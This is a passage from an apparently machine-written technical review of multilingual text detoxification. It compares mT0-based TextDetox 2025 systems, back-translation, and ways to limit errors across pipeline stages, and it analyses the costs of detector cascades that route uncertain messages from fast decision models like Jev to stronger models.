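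Even models from different companies make some of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. This agreement was higher between models from the same company, and between more accurate models, even those from different companies. Using two of the best models therefore doesn't guarantee independent checks.

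*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues' result. It looked at questions to which Qwen2.5-14B repeatedly gave the same wrong answer, and found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them. The two results are compatible, because Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong, whereas the 9.6% is a share of all the questions on which Qwen was consistently wrong, including those that Llama answered correctly. A second model can therefore catch many errors, even though the two often agree when both are wrong.

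Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested this on longer texts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, which contained 150 planted errors. Two reviews by Claude in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of them with a review by a different model raised this to 56.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, so some of the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. A cheaper outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Claude.

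None of these studies used detoxified messages. Replacing only AMEND's critics with another company's model would be a good test of how many bad rewrites the shared model lets through.

### Adding stages to mT0

Several systems in TextDetox 2025 were built around mT0, the fine-tuned rewriter that Dementieva and colleagues used as a baseline. The table gives each system's J scores. The back-translation baseline uses a different rewriter, BART, but its results are also relevant to whether staging helps.

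| System | Nine languages, automatic | Nine languages, judge | Six new languages, automatic | Six new languages, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mT0 alone | 0.675 | 0.768 | 0.572 | 0.641 |
| ylmmcl: word tags, mT0 and a classifier | 0.612 | 0.714 | 0.471 | 0.530 |
| sky.Duan: mT0 fused with Qwen3 | 0.676 | 0.765 | 0.501 | 0.668 |
| Team Pratham: mT0 and word filters | 0.676 | 0.768 | 0.575 | 0.639 |
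| jellyproll: mT0 and word replacement in three languages | 0.675 | 0.768 | 0.605 | 0.648 |
| Back-translation through English | 0.481 | 0.458 | 0.342 | 0.254 |
| Copying the input | 0.475 | 0.432 | 0.482 | 0.429 |

These comparisons are between competition entries, most of which differ from plain mT0 in several ways at once. They are not ablations, in which a researcher removes one part of a system and keeps the rest fixed.

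### A loop that checks only toxicity

The ylmmcl system comes closest to a full pipeline, and it scored below plain mT0 on both groups of languages. According to *ylmmcl at Multilingual Text Detoxification 2025*, the system first puts tags around any word in the message that appears on a list of toxic terms. The team's fine-tuned mT0 then rewrites the message, prompted to pay special attention to the tagged words. A small classifier checks the result, and if it is still classified as toxic, mT0 rewrites it once more.

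On the nine languages, the extra stages left average non-toxicity unchanged at 0.88 but lowered similarity from 0.87 to 0.81 and fluency from 0.87 to 0.83. On the new languages, they raised non-toxicity from 0.80 to 0.84 but lowered similarity from 0.85 to 0.72.

The team's examples show some of the failures. The second pass sometimes produced "Please be kind" regardless of the message. The classifier accepts such a sentence because it checks only toxicity. As the paper describes it, the second pass starts from the first rewrite, so it can't restore anything the first pass dropped. In another failure, "worthless scum like you" became "People like you can't keep vandalizing it", which invents an accusation.

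The team also changed mT0, so the loop may not be the main cause of the low score. They trained the model on 3,600 human-written pairs and 600 artificial ones, made by inserting listed words into template sentences. This could have harmed a model already trained carefully for the task. A run with the new mT0 but no classifier would separate the two explanations.

It isn't certain which system produced the submission. The organisers' overview describes one that translates messages into English, rewrites them with three models, picks the best output by automatic scores and translates it back. The team's paper describes a single rewriter working in the original language and mentions translation as part of earlier versions, but it also attributes the poor Chinese results partly to "the translation-based approach". If the final system did translate, this could account for much of the lost meaning.

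### A second model and word filters

*Sky.Duan at TextDetox CLEF 2025/Multilingual Text Detoxification 2025* (Duan, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which mT0 and Alibaba's Qwen3 rewrite each message in parallel. A language model "with advanced reasoning capabilities", such as Qwen3, then compares the two versions and combines them. Combining them is reasonable because mT0 specialises in detoxification and Qwen3 has broader knowledge of language. The models are also prompted to prefer changing words to rewriting sentences.

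The system's score of 0.676 on the nine languages is almost no evidence about this design, because in eight of them its J score is identical to mT0's to three decimal places. Its non-toxicity, similarity and fluency scores in those languages also match mT0's to within 0.001, so the submitted rewrites must have been almost entirely mT0's. The J scores differ only in Chinese, where the system scored 0.551 and mT0 scored 0.543. The paper mentions a strategy for choosing models by language, which may have selected mT0 alone for the other eight.

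The outputs do differ on the new languages. The automatic measures rate the system below mT0 in every language except Hebrew, while the LLM judge rates it above mT0 in every language except Tatar. The judge's ratings may be more reliable here, because the automatic measures give free rewrites lower scores. Duan and colleagues don't report results for mT0 or Qwen3 alone, so we can't tell whether the reasoning step improved on using Qwen3's version.

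*Team Pratham at TextDetox CLEF 2025/Multilingual Text Detoxification 2025* (Shah, Shah and Kale, 2025) comes closer to an ablation, reporting three versions of one system. In the filtered version, mT0 rewrites the message, and a word-list filter then removes, masks or replaces any remaining offensive words. In the translated version, messages in the six new languages are translated into English (Hebrew into Arabic), mT0 rewrites them, and a translation model translates them back. The hybrid version combines both methods.

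Plain mT0 had an average J of 0.572 over the six new languages. Filters left it almost unchanged at 0.571, while translation raised it to 0.591. Using both gave 0.587, slightly less than translation alone. Translation helped most in Hebrew and Tatar but lowered the score in Italian.

These differences may not be fully reliable. Shah and colleagues say they used the development data, which had only 100 sentences in each new language. But the filtered version's scores exactly match the team's official test scores in 12 of the 15 languages, so the versions may not have been tested on the same sentences. The match also suggests that the team submitted something close to the filtered version, although the paper presents the hybrid as the final system.

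The Chinese results suggest that a filter can make an acceptable rewrite worse. Compared with plain mT0, the submitted system raised non-toxicity from 0.75 to 0.79 but lowered fluency from 0.84 to 0.81, and J fell from 0.543 to 0.533. To catch this, the verifier would need to check the text again after filtering.

The jellyproll entry added less to mT0 and did better. It kept mT0's output unchanged in most languages, but replaced listed words in Hinglish and combined word replacement with mT0 in Japanese and Tatar. J rose from 0.351 to 0.449 in Hinglish, from 0.582 to 0.644 in Japanese and from 0.580 to 0.617 in Tatar. The change in method is probably responsible, because scores in the other languages are the same as mT0's. The gains were smaller in the judge's scores, and the Hinglish result is only a little above the 0.419 for copying the input. Still, this is the best evidence among the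 mT0 systems that an extra stage can help, and it comes from languages that mT0 had not learned to detoxify.

### Translating to English and back

In the back-translation baseline, a translation model translates the message into English, a BART model trained on ParaDetox rewrites it, and the translation model translates the result back into the original language. This lets a platform use the large English training set for languages without training pairs.

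The baseline scored 0.684 in English, where it needs no translation. On the six new languages it averaged 0.342, while copying the toxic input unchanged scored 0.482. Its rewrites averaged 0.89 for non-toxicity, against 0.80 for mT0, but only 0.58 for similarity and 0.61 for fluency. In Tatar, the judge's scores for keeping the meaning averaged 0.085.

Multiplying the stages' success rates gives a fair estimate here. BART receives only the English translation, and the final translation step receives only BART's output, so neither can restore what an earlier step lost. If each of the three steps preserved 85% of the meaning, about 61% would remain.

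Shah and colleagues' translated version did much better, scoring 0.650 in Tatar against 0.254 for the baseline, even though it used a smaller translation model. Its similarity score in Tatar, 0.912, was higher than that of their filtered version, which didn't translate at all. Translating a message into another language and back would normally change more of its wording, so the team may have translated only some of the messages. The scores are therefore weak evidence that back-translation works.

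### Ways to limit the damage

One remedy is to pass probabilities between stages instead of labels. A type predictor that assigns 55% to "profanity" and 45% to "insult" normally passes on only "profanity". If it passed on both probabilities, the rewriter could write a candidate for each type and the verifier could select one. In the example of 100 texts, if the right type were among the top two labels for 90% of them, passing on both would help about as much as halving the type predictor's errors, adding about two good rewrites.

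A set of possible answers can also miss the right one, and the risk that at least one set does so grows with every stage. *PASC* (Kotte, 2026) studies pipelines in which each stage returns a set of answers large enough to include the right one with a chosen probability. If a developer chooses 90% for each of six stages, and the stages' errors are independent, all six sets contain the right answer 0.9⁶ = 53% of the time. The paper reports the same figure for a six-stage pipeline whose stages were calibrated separately.

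PASC calibrates the stages together. For each example with known answers, it records the worst score that any stage gave the right answer. It uses these scores to set one threshold for the whole pipeline, which guarantees that every stage's set contains the right answer at the chosen rate, provided that new texts resemble the examples. When Kotte tested it on Twitter and Wikipedia data that didn't resemble the examples, PASC still met its target, while separate calibration fell to 59%. These tests were about recognising names in text. In detoxification, larger sets would also mean more candidates to write and check.

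Reasoning could make this remedy less useful. Chegini and colleagues found that reasoning pushes detectors' scores towards 0 or 1 even when the verdict is wrong, so a score of 0.99 gives the next stage little more information than a label. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026) also warns that such a signal can change in meaning when one component passes it to another. For example, a detector may give a message 0.55 because it could be either a threat or a joke. If the rewriter treats 0.55 as "mildly toxic", it may make only a light edit to a serious threat.

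Giving every stage the source text addresses a different problem: later stages build on earlier mistakes. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) tracks false statements through a pipeline of language models. In one case, an early stage gives a company's costs as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion, and the next stage calculates a growth rate from the wrong figure. GPT-4o detected 72.0% of such errors at the first stage but only 50.9% at the fourth, by which point the false statement fits the text around it. This is a good reason to check early and to include the original in later checks. In detoxification the original is short, so including it adds little to the input. Both the ylmmcl loop and back-translation might have recovered lost meaning if their later steps had used it.

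It may be better to withhold the earlier stages' opinions from later ones. Song describes an earlier pilot in which reviewers who could see previous reviewers' conclusions merely confirmed them. A verifier should therefore probably not see the rewriter's explanation of why the rewrite is faithful.

A pipeline can also abstain. In the example, publishing every rewrite would release 72 good ones and 18 bad ones. The verifier sends back 21.6 of these, of which 7.2 are good and 14.4 are bad. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens to the rejected rewrites. An author can easily approve a good one, but a platform that deletes rejected messages loses it. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a well-calibrated risk estimate doesn't by itself determine the right action. AMEND can abstain, but Wang doesn't report how often this prevented a bad rewrite. TextDetox offers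 no evidence either, because it gives no credit for declining to rewrite.

The last remedy is to train the stages together, and the best evidence for it comes from problem-solving. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that models trained to check their own solutions became much better at checking, including on solutions from another model. Models trained only to produce solutions improved little as checkers, and some got worse. So a good rewriter won't necessarily become a good verifier unless it is also trained to verify.

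The ylmmcl team trained its rewriter and classifier separately, so the classifier learned to recognise toxic comments, but its training data didn't include rewrites like "Please be kind" labelled as failures. Joint training could include such rewrites and teach the verifier to reject them. The labels would need to come from people or an independent model, because a verifier trained on labels from the rewriter's own model will learn to accept that model's mistakes.

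## Cost, delay and which texts to send to a reasoning model

Every message passes through the detector, but only flagged messages reach the rewriter. A slightly more expensive detector therefore adds to the cost of every message, while a slow, expensive rewriter may be affordable if few messages are flagged.

### What a cascade costs

In a cascade, a cheap model reads every message and passes some of them on to a more expensive one. The average cost per message is

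c₁ + r × c₂

where c₁ is the cost of the cheap model, c₂ is the cost of the expensive one, and r is the share of messages sent on. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives an example in which the second model costs 100 times as much as the first and receives 20% of the messages. If c₁ is 1, the average is 1 + 0.2 × 100 = 21, about a fifth of the cost of sending everything to the expensive model. (The guide gets 20.8, because it leaves out the first model's cost for messages that go on to the second.) The second model accounts for 20 of the 21 units, so reducing r saves far more than making the first model cheaper.

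For a staged rewriter, c₂ can be large. In the comparison of AMEND's two versions, Wang counted 9.45 model calls per text for AMEND Lite and 13.19 for the older version. They took 38.0 and 54.6 seconds per text, respectively. However, AMEND Lite reused the older version's assessments of the original messages. Run on its own, it would need an estimated 12.45 calls, which removes most of the saving in calls. If 5% of messages reach AMEND Lite, it adds an average of 0.05 × 12.45 = 0.62 calls per message.

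The average delay is less informative. It is 1.9 seconds (five per cent of 38 seconds), but most messages go straight through, and the author of a flagged one waits 38 seconds or more. Wang ran the model on an Apple computer, and data-centre hardware would be faster. At the measured speed, a platform that rewrites 50,000 of its million daily messages would need about 22 of these Apple computers running non-stop.

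Most messages are harmless, so r depends heavily on the detector's false positive rate. In the earlier example of 100,000 comments, the fine-tuned Llama flagged 1.8% of them without reasoning, at a 1% false positive rate. With reasoning on and the threshold left at 0.5, it flagged about 16.5%. AMEND Lite would add 0.22 calls per message in the first setting and 2.1 in the second. The second setting catches almost twice as many toxic comments but requires about nine times as many rewriting calls.

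### Fast decision models

Two studies from October 2026 tested a new kind of model, called a fast decision model or "System One model", that could serve as the cheap first step. It reads a text, a question and a list of allowed answers, and returns a probability for each answer without generating text. A platform can write its own definition of toxicity into the question, as with a prompted language model, and still get a score like a classifier's.

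The best-known example is Jev, a hosted service that TypeSafe AI released in September 2026. In *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, TypeSafe's founder, Almeida (2026), claims that Jev answers in 70 to 500 milliseconds, which can be 40 to 200 times faster than existing models of similar ability. Almeida also says that Jev's answers are more accurate when its confidence is higher. The listed price is $0.042 per million input tokens, with no charge for output.

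Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026), in *To Jev or Not?*, measured accuracy, speed and price themselves. They tested Jev and five other decision-model set-ups on four English datasets of hate speech:

- Dynamic, with 4,120 texts that people wrote to fool classifiers;
- MHS, with 3,203 comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter;
- HateXplain, with 1,924 posts from Twitter and the lightly moderated network Gab;
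- HateCheck, with 3,728 constructed test cases, such as threats and replies that condemn hate.

The comparison models included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol, both with reasoning turned off. The table gives macro-F1 for some of the models, and their median time and cost on HateCheck. Laya and Decider are open models that ran on the researchers' own server.

| Model | Dynamic | MHS | HateXplain | HateCheck | Time per text | Cost per 1,000 texts |
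|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 48 ms | own server |
| Decider | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 134 ms | own server |
| Jev | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.96 | 336 ms | $0.033 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.97 | 844 ms | $0.120 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.98 | 1,426 ms | $1.177 |

On HateCheck, Jev came within 1.6 points of Sol at about 3% of the cost. The gap between them was 7 points on Dynamic. On MHS, the small Decider model beat both OpenAI models by 11 points or more. Because results vary this much between benchmarks, a platform can't choose a detector from just one.

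Jev's median time is within the range that Almeida gives, but Jev was only about four times as fast as Sol and 2.5 times as fast as Luna. Almeida assumes that leading language models take between 3 and 329 seconds to respond. Luna and Sol responded much faster here because they gave short answers without reasoning. Much of the claimed speed advantage may therefore be over models that write at length.

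At these prices, a cascade in which Jev processes every message and Sol processes 5% of them would cost 0.033 + 0.05 × 1.177 = $0.092 per 1,000 messages. Turning on Sol's reasoning would raise its cost, because users also pay for reasoning tokens. Even if Sol's cost rose tenfold, the cascade would cost $0.62 per 1,000 messages, about half the price of sending every message to Sol without reasoning.

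*Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) tested Jev and Laya on five benchmarks. On 14,046 tweets, Jev judged 74.4% correctly, while the best version of Detoxify, a family of toxicity classifiers, judged 81.0% correctly. Their F1 scores were almost equal, at 66.1% for Jev and 65.7% for Detoxify. On offensive or normal posts from HateXplain, Jev's F1 was 65.5%, against at most 57.0% for Detoxify. An ordinary classifier is therefore still a reasonable first step for a platform whose definition of toxicity is close to the one the classifier learned.

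In another benchmark, models identify which community rule a Reddit comment breaks, if any. Always answering "none" scores 50%. Jev scored 53.6% with all the rules and five similar comments that moderators had already judged. GPT-5.2's published scores, from the comment alone, were 54.1% at its low reasoning setting and 55.0% at its high one, so extra reasoning seems to have helped very little here.

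Showing a model past decisions on similar cases may be a cheaper way to improve accuracy than reasoning. On 3,689 posts from the social network Bluesky, five such cases raised Jev's accuracy from 84.0% to 86.7%. But giving Laya five similar cases lowered its accuracy on the tweets from 72.6% to 59.6%, so a platform would have to test this with its own model.

### Sending uncertain texts to a stronger model

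Paschalides and colleagues also tested a cascade. It used Sol's labels for the 20% of texts where Laya's scores for "hate" and "non-hate" were closest, and Laya's labels for the rest. The table gives the macro-F1 scores.

| Dataset | Laya alone | Laya, with 20% sent to Sol | Sol alone | Jev alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| MHS | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| HateXplain | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.74 |

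The MHS result is the most interesting because the cascade did better than either model alone. Sol was slightly worse than Laya overall but must have been better on the texts that were difficult for Laya. On Dynamic, much of the gain comes from Sol being the better model, because sending it a random 20% of the texts would have added roughly 0.05 of the 0.07 gain.

A more expensive second model doesn't always help. When the uncertain texts went to Luna instead of Sol, the score on HateXplain fell to 0.71. Luna caught 94% of the hateful posts in that dataset, but only 49% of the posts it flagged were hateful.

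A better first model can also help more than adding a second step. Sending a fifth of the texts to Sol costs $0.235 per 1,000 texts, seven times the price of Jev, yet Jev alone scored ten points higher than the cascade on Dynamic. Paschalides and colleagues didn't time the cascade as a whole. Judging by the median times, most texts would take about 0.05 seconds and the rest about 1.5 seconds.

Sol did not reason in this test, so the gains come from using a stronger model and don't show whether reasoning helps. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) compared an unnamed fast decision model with 14 leading language models at high reasoning settings. The fast model scored a toxic comment above a harmless one 83% of the time, and the others did so 84% to 91% of the time. Only one of the 14 was significantly better than the fast model, but the test used just 56 comments, so it could easily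 have missed a real advantage.

Li and Chen (2026), in *JevCascade*, found that sending the least certain texts to a larger model gives better results for the same money than asking the same cheap model several times. Their tests covered general tasks such as sorting news by topic, not toxicity. How much this cascade saved depended on the first model. On news topics, the small model was almost as accurate as the largest (88.8% against 89.2%), and a cascade matched the largest at 1.04 times the small model's cost. On science questions, where the small model scored 61.6% and the largest 94.4%, matching the largest took 5.88 times the small model's cost.

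### Mistakes that look certain

Routing by confidence works only if the detector gives its mistakes low confidence scores. On the Bluesky posts, Mazzoni and Failla found that Jev reported a confidence of at least 0.8 for 71.9% of its decisions, and that 94.3% of those were correct. Jev made about 13 mistakes per 100 posts. A platform that sent decisions below 0.8 to a second model would recheck about nine of these mistakes but not the other four, which had scores of 0.8 or higher.

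The method would work less well elsewhere. On HateXplain, a quarter of Jev's confident decisions were wrong. Laya's confidence was no use on the Bluesky posts, where 63.4% of its confident decisions were correct, compared with 66.0% of all its decisions.

Reasoning makes the problem worse, because few of a reasoning detector's mistakes look uncertain enough to send on. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) also found that chain-of-thought prompting inflated their models' confidence in moderation, so they left reasoning-based signals out of their results.

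The detector that decides what to send on should therefore answer directly, and the reasoning model should see only the messages with uncertain scores. The reasoning model's overconfidence does less harm at this second stage. If 3% of harmless messages have uncertain scores and the reasoning model wrongly calls a fifth of them toxic, it mislabels only 0.6% of all harmless messages, however certain it is.

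Bachar and colleagues replace raw confidence with a small model trained to predict whether a language model's verdict is correct. The small model's inputs are the probabilities of the possible answers, the language model's stated confidence, and whether the language model's output marked the evidence or the policy as inconclusive. In their tests, this balanced accuracy and cost better than the existing measures of uncertainty. If the last input shows that evidence is missing, a reasoning model may do no better without the rest of the conversation.

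A detector can also give a confident score to a comment that people disagree on. Yadav's fast model gave "Thank you for clearly demonstrating your lack of a functioning brain" a toxicity score of 0.96, but only 59% of human raters called it toxic. To find such comments, Yadav asked the model six narrower questions, such as whether the comment was an insult or a threat, and measured how close the answers were to 50%. This measure ranked a heavily disputed comment above a less disputed one 75% of the time. The model's overall confidence did so 46% of the time, no better than chance, but it was the better predictor of which automatic decisions would be serious mistakes.

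More reasoning can't settle a disagreement about what counts as rude, so when a comment is disputed, it makes more sense for a detoxification pipeline to show the author an optional rewrite than to send the comment to a reasoning model.

### Routing rules

The first texts to send to a reasoning model are those that score close to the platform's threshold, which is often not the 0.5 used as the dividing line in the cascade with Laya. A platform with a threshold of 0.70 might send on everything between 0.55 and 0.85 and adjust the range to its budget. At the measured prices for Jev and Sol, a budget of $0.10 per 1,000 messages would pay for sending on (0.10 − 0.033) / 1.177 = 5.7% of them.

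Whether a second opinion is worth buying also depends on what a mistake costs. Sol without reasoning costs about 0.12 cents per text, so if it lowers the chance of a mistake by ten percentage points, it saves money when a mistake costs more than about 1.2 cents.

Implicit toxicity needs a separate routing rule because detectors often give it a low score. The fast model could also answer whether a message is sarcastic, uses coded language or depends on an earlier message. If any of these applies, the pipeline could send the message and its conversation to the reasoning model. When Paschalides and colleagues replaced Jev's single question with two narrower ones on HateCheck, the cost rose by 64%, but only to $0.054 per 1,000 texts. Using these answers for routing would be safer than building the verdict from them. Across the other three datasets, combining narrower answers into a verdict significantly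 improved macro-F1 in 6 of 30 comparisons and lowered it in 11. These studies don't show whether a reasoning model would judge the selected texts any better.

Rewrites that fail the verifier's check are the cheapest group to send to a reasoning model. In the earlier example of 100 toxic texts, the verifier rejected 24% of the rewrites. If 5% of all messages reach the rewriter, that is 1.2% of traffic, and a reasoning model that cost one cent per text would add $0.12 per 1,000 messages. This rule also selects texts by a failed check of the rewrite rather than by the detector's confidence. However, it misses bad rewrites that the verifier accepted. The evidence that reasoning models rewrite better is also mixed, so the platform should compare the second attempt with one from a different model that answers directly.

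Possible threats should go to a human moderator instead, because fast decision models do not yet identify them reliably. All six set-ups that Paschalides and colleagues tested scored a macro-F1 above 0.92 at identifying which group a text referred to, but none scored above 0.54 at distinguishing threats from other kinds of hateful conduct. A platform would have to accept some false alarms in the moderators' queue.

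These rules miss messages, harmless or toxic, that the detector confidently misjudges and that show no other warning sign. To estimate how many there are, a platform can send a random 1% of the remaining messages to the second model and have people check the cases where the two models disagree. With Sol, the model calls would cost about $0.012 per 1,000 messages.
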